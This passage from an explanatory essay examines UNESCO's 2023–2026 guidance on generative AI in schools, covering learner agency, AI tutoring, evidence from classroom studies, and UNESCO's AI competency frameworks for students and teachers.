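The New York rule is stricter than the UNESCO minimum in that it pauses all student use, supervised or not, while Miao and Holmes were concerned with children talking to a chatbot on their own. The Spanish tutor would not be allowed even on a shared screen if pupils were the ones using it. A chatbot that helped a newly arrived child with English might be allowed if the city counted it as assistive technology. The ban also saves each school from having to decide which tools are safe, which may be part of its appeal. But it can't control what pupils do on their phones at home, where they are most likely to talk to a chatbot on their own.

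### The technical claims that have dated

Miao and Holmes were cautious partly because of how they understood generative AI to work. They wrote that a model analyses how words, pixels or other elements are distributed in its training data, then identifies and repeats common patterns. They concluded that it could produce new content but no new ideas or solutions to real-world challenges, because it didn't understand the objects and social relations that words refer to.

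A later result is hard to fit into this account. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported a proof of a long-open conjecture that carries his name, about how much faster a quantum computer can be than an ordinary one. It implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that an AI research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof-checking program Lean verified it, and human experts have since worked through it and understood it. The system can't have been repeating a common pattern in Miao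 and Holmes's sense, because nobody had proved the conjecture before.

In fairness, the 2023 guidance was about the chatbots of that year, which were far weaker than later ones, and a theorem about quantum computers isn't the kind of real-world challenge that involves social relations. But the guidance used "cannot" where "cannot yet" would have been safer, since officials would be consulting it for years.

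Their warning that fluent output may be wrong has held up better. Experts could trust the proof because a program had checked every step, but no such program exists for a chatbot's account of the French Revolution or its advice to an unhappy twelve-year-old. The rules on age, data and validation also don't depend on the models being unoriginal. If anything, a more capable chatbot would be better at manipulating a child, and that risk was one reason for the age limit. The dated claim does more harm in the classroom, where a teacher who believed it might set an unfamiliar problem as homework and assume no chatbot could solve it.

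## What did the 2023 and 2024 texts say AI should and should not do for learners?

In 2023 Miao and Holmes wanted pupils to use generative AI to extend their thinking, but feared they would rely on it instead of thinking for themselves. They also thought it could eventually coach pupils in basic skills, though they called this use unproven. In 2024 Miao and two new co-authors set out what students and teachers should learn about AI, including when not to use it.

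### Why agency was "a key danger"

In section 4.2 of the 2023 guidance, Miao and Holmes say "a key danger" of generative AI is that it could undermine human agency, the capacity of learners and teachers to think and decide for themselves and take responsibility for the result. People who use a chatbot for writing or other creative work may come to rely on it without meaning to, and then their own abilities don't develop.

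For example, a teacher may set an 800-word essay on the causes of the First World War so that pupils practise planning and writing. A pupil who has a chatbot write the essay misses that practice. The tutoring systems that Miao and colleagues criticised in 2021 chose a pupil's next exercise, but the pupil still had to do it.

Miao and Holmes ask for seven protections:

1. Tell learners about the data a tool collects and its possible effects on them, much as the 2021 guidance had asked.
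2. Protect learners' own motivation to grow and learn, and people's control over how they study, teach and do research.
3. Prevent uses that would deprive learners of chances to develop cognitive abilities and social skills by observing the real world, doing experiments, talking with other people and reasoning independently.
4. Make sure learners have enough social contact and see enough creative work by humans, and keep them from becoming addicted to or dependent on the tools.
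5. Use the tools to reduce the pressure of homework and exams.
6. Ask researchers, teachers and learners what they think before deploying a tool across an institution, and encourage them to question its methods, its accuracy and the kind of teaching it imposes.
7. Don't hand responsibility for high-stakes decisions to an AI system.

The third protection is the strictest. Taken literally, it would rule out almost everything, because any tool that saves effort also removes some practice. A pupil who asks a chatbot to summarise a chapter misses practice at summarising, which defeats the purpose of a lesson on summarising but may matter very little in a lesson on the French Revolution. The teacher therefore has to decide what each task is for, because nobody else is in a position to. A ministry could write the principle into its policy, but it couldn't list forbidden uses that made sense in every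 classroom.

The fifth protection is hard to reconcile with the third, because the quickest way for a chatbot to relieve the pressure of homework is to do it for the pupil. Miao and Holmes can't have meant that, but they don't explain what they did mean. They may have been thinking of explanations for pupils who get stuck in the evening, or of teachers setting fewer repetitive tasks.

A school could still let software make recommendations on high-stakes decisions, such as which pupils to promote, as long as a person decided. That requirement protects pupils only if the person has the time and confidence to disagree with the software. An official who approves 300 recommendations in an afternoon is formally responsible for the decisions but has little real control over them.

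### The coach

In section 5 of the same document, Miao and Holmes deny that drill and practice is outdated. They want generative AI to revive it for foundational skills, which they say include listening, pronunciation, writing, basic arithmetic, art and coding. They think that with ethical and pedagogical guidance, the tools could become a "1:1 coach" that lets learners practise at their own pace.

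The argument for this is fairly strong. A child learning to pronounce Spanish or add fractions needs many attempts with quick correction, and a teacher with 30 pupils can't listen to all of them. Participants in the Beijing conference had already warned in 2019 against neglecting literacy and numeracy in favor of new AI skills. A coach that makes pupils do the work also doesn't threaten their agency the way an essay-writing service does.

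Miao and Holmes didn't leave it at a general recommendation. They suggested that teachers, learners and researchers design each use together, and they examined their examples under six headings. For a language coach, the entries come to roughly this:

| Heading | The language coach |
|---|---|
| Suitable subject or problem | Language learning, including conversation practice |
| Expected outcome | Better listening, speaking and writing, through feedback, corrections and examples |
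| Suitable tools | Ones that are available locally and well tested, preferably open-source, and that meet a specific need |
| Requirements for users | An age limit for independent conversations, some motivation of their own, and the ability to question and check what the AI suggests |
| Teaching method and sample prompts | The teacher has learners ask for a conversation, for corrections, or for questions that help them write on a topic |
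| Risks | Stereotypes and culturally insensitive language, formulaic writing, less contact with people and fewer points of view |

The first column of the original table is labelled "potential but unproven uses". A hurried teacher could easily miss this, because the rows look like lesson plans and come with prompts to copy. The label means Miao and Holmes were proposing that schools try a language coach and find out whether it works. Elsewhere in the guidance, they ask for local tests that build up evidence over time.

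If the coach works only for learners who already have some motivation, as the entry on users suggests, it will probably help the keen pupils first. A human tutor can notice that a pupil is bored and tell a joke, or insist that the pupil keep working.

The same chatbot may be both the coach and the essay-writing service, which also creates a practical difficulty. A pupil can type "ask me questions to help me write this", but it is quicker to type "write this".

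### Testing the worry and the hope

Holmes, who helped propose the coach, has since stressed the arguments against it. His essay for The UNESCO Courier's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) draws on the philosopher Gert Biesta's three functions of education: giving children knowledge and skills, bringing them into social and cultural groups, and helping them become individuals who think independently and take responsibility for their lives. Holmes argues that AI tools rarely help with the last two. He also worries that richer students will keep their teachers while poorer ones make do with computers.

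Holmes's evidence on learning is more mixed than he makes it look. Several pooled analyses of earlier studies found that ChatGPT improved academic performance, but the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath criticised their methods. Holmes concludes that the effect was more or less zero. But if the analyses are as bad as Horvath thinks, they can't show whether ChatGPT had an effect.

Holmes then describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students in Türkiye. Students with ChatGPT did better while they had it, and worse than the others once they lost it. He mentions two groups, but Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues (2024), who ran the experiment, report three in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a version that offered hints prepared with teachers' help and avoided giving answers. The third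 had only its usual books and notes.

During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had worked from books, while the hinting version did no significant harm. These results are good evidence for the worry about agency, but suggest that design can remove much of the danger. They aren't good evidence for the coach, because students who practised with hints did no better in the exam than those with books.

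The other study Holmes relies on is weaker. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded brain activity while people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. But the study had only 54 participants, all adults, and less brain activity during one essay is very different from the "cognitive atrophy" that Holmes mentions.

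In the same issue of The UNESCO Courier, the journalist Amélie Reichmuth reports that many Swedish schools gave each student a laptop. The policy didn't improve results, and it had small negative effects in mathematics among students from less-educated backgrounds. Much of the money went on hardware instead of teaching methods or teacher training. A laptop isn't a tutor, and Swedish schools adopted laptops well before ChatGPT, but together with the experiment in Türkiye, the Swedish results suggest that giving students access to a tool isn't enough.

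### From the tools to the people

If so much depends on how people use AI, checking the tools is not enough. In 2023, Miao and Holmes asked governments to build AI skills among learners and teachers. The two competency frameworks define those skills. UNESCO launched both during Digital Learning Week 2024, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *UNESCO AI competency Framework for Students and Teachers*.

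The student framework, by Miao and Shiohira, has four dimensions and three levels, which makes 12 competencies:

| Dimension | Understand | Apply | Create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred mindset | Human agency: seeing that people lead and control AI | Holding people to account for what AI does | Acting as a critical citizen where AI is widespread |
| Ethics | Taking in ethical principles as habits of one's own | Using AI safely and keeping to local rules | Building ethical principles into a system from the start |
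| Techniques and applications | Knowing what AI is and how developers train it | Working with data, code and open-source tools | Making and testing tools for a particular task |
| System design | Problem scoping: deciding whether and where AI fits | Planning how the parts of a system work together | Criticising a system and improving it |

Each competency comes with curricular goals, teaching methods and suitable learning environments. Many of these don't need a computer. For human agency, for instance, teachers can stage a conflict between opposing positions in an offline classroom.

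The first level is basic literacy for every citizen. On the slides for his Hong Kong keynote in May 2026, Miao marked the second as the level all students should master before leaving school, and the third as extended or elective work. Expecting all students to master the second level is ambitious, because it includes the architecture of AI systems, "advanced technical skills" and project management, and many countries lack enough teachers able to teach it.

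Miao and Cukurova's framework for teachers has five dimensions and 15 competencies:

| Dimension | Acquire | Deepen | Create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred mindset | Human agency: weighing AI's benefits and risks critically | Keeping people answerable for decisions | Taking responsibility for AI's effects on society |
| Ethics | Knowing the main principles | Using AI safely and within the law | Helping to write the rules |
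| Foundations and applications | Understanding and trying out basic tools | Comparing tools and using them with skill | Adapting tools and making new ones with others |
| Teaching with AI | Planning lessons in which AI helps | Fitting AI into the design of learning | Using AI to change how teaching works |
| Professional development | Using AI to keep learning throughout a career | Using AI to learn with colleagues | Using AI to transform the profession |

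In the teacher framework, only the first level is for all teachers. Miao reserves the other two for "master" and "expert" teachers, so he expects every school-leaver, but not every teacher, to reach the middle level of their framework. The two frameworks' levels don't measure the same things, but students may still struggle to reach the middle level if their teacher has only reached the first.

Both grids put agency first but set different goals for it. Students should understand that people lead the development of AI, that laws and institutions can control it, and that human and machine agency affect each other. A student could understand all of this and still rely on a chatbot to do their writing. Teachers should learn that over-reliance on AI weakens thinking skills, and some basic ways to prevent this. The danger Miao and Holmes described in 2023 was mostly to students, but the plainest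 warning about it is in the goals for teachers.

The choice not to use AI has a firmer place. At the first level, under problem scoping, students learn to think critically about when people shouldn't use AI. At the third level, they learn to improve an AI system, reconfigure it or shut it down. Both goals belong to the dimension on system design, so they concern whether somebody should build or run a system for a given problem, though a good teacher could easily extend the question to whether students should use AI for homework.

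The idea of preparing people for AI predates 2024. Participants in Beijing had called for AI literacy at all levels of society, and the 2021 guidance included skills for living with AI among its targets. For Miao the idea may go back much further, since a University of Hong Kong speaker biography credits him with leading the introduction of AI into China's school curriculum before he joined UNESCO. The 2024 frameworks turned this general aim into something a curriculum office can use to write lessons and assessments.

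Miao also continued to demand control over the tools. His slides list five steps for putting the teacher framework into practice, and the first is to regulate AI and make sure that schools get trustworthy products. He calls teachers' competence "only the necessary condition" for using AI well, and adds that nobody should hold teachers accountable for conditions outside their duties. Like the participants in Beijing, he wants governments to weigh AI against their other priorities, since many teachers are overloaded or work with equipment too old to run it. Without these safeguards, a ministry could misuse the frameworks by buying a poor product, training the staff and then blaming them for the results.

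### Miao in Hong Kong

By 2026 Miao was putting some of this more sharply. Miao's slides describe AI as "far from a sufficient maturity" for education. He lists four things still missing: safe underlying models, specialised tools, skilled users and supporters, and social contracts. A diagram of teachers, students and AI shows AI undermining students' agency, intellectual development and creativity, and threatening teachers' agency and rights. Another slide asks for "critical AI citizens, not AI addicts". (The abstract on the event page is for a talk by Inge Molenaar, another speaker, and doesn't describe Miao's views.)

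On a slide, Miao describes AI for education as a "spillover effect" of AI competence. He seems to mean that people must first learn to understand and judge AI, and that better teaching with it will follow. He calls administrative or commercial hype without such competence "anti-educational". On this view, a ministry should build that competence before buying AI tutors.

The slides describe education's role in building AI competence as "verified", but Miao had less evidence for this than the word suggests. His main example is China, and the slides put its share of the world's AI talent at 47% in 2022. China's national standards with AI-related content date from 2004, 2017 and later. Most people working as AI researchers in 2022 had left school before the 2017 standard could reach them, so only the 2004 standard could have shaped many of them. The figure also covers only AI talent, and a country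 can produce excellent AI researchers while its other pupils copy their homework from a chatbot.

The frameworks have still spread quickly. Miao reports that more than 50 countries are developing or completing national AI competency frameworks, up from seven, and that UNESCO's seminars have trained over 1,500 policy-makers from around 130 countries. The Chinese province of Guangdong published frameworks for students and teachers in March 2025, and Egypt endorsed one for teachers that October. These figures measure what governments have written or begun to write, and children may not notice any effect for years.

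Miao is now adapting the frameworks for universities. He had 1,178 higher education teachers from 68 countries evaluate the competencies. Ethical principles and safe use rated highest, at 97% each, the three competencies on teaching with AI scored between 86% and 89%, and using AI to transform one's profession rated lowest, at 80%. His draft for university staff adds a dimension on research and widens "human agency" to "human agency and wellbeing". The survey measured which competencies teachers think are worth learning. Testing whether learning them protects agency would require teaching them to one group of students and not to another, then giving both groups the same exam without chatbots.
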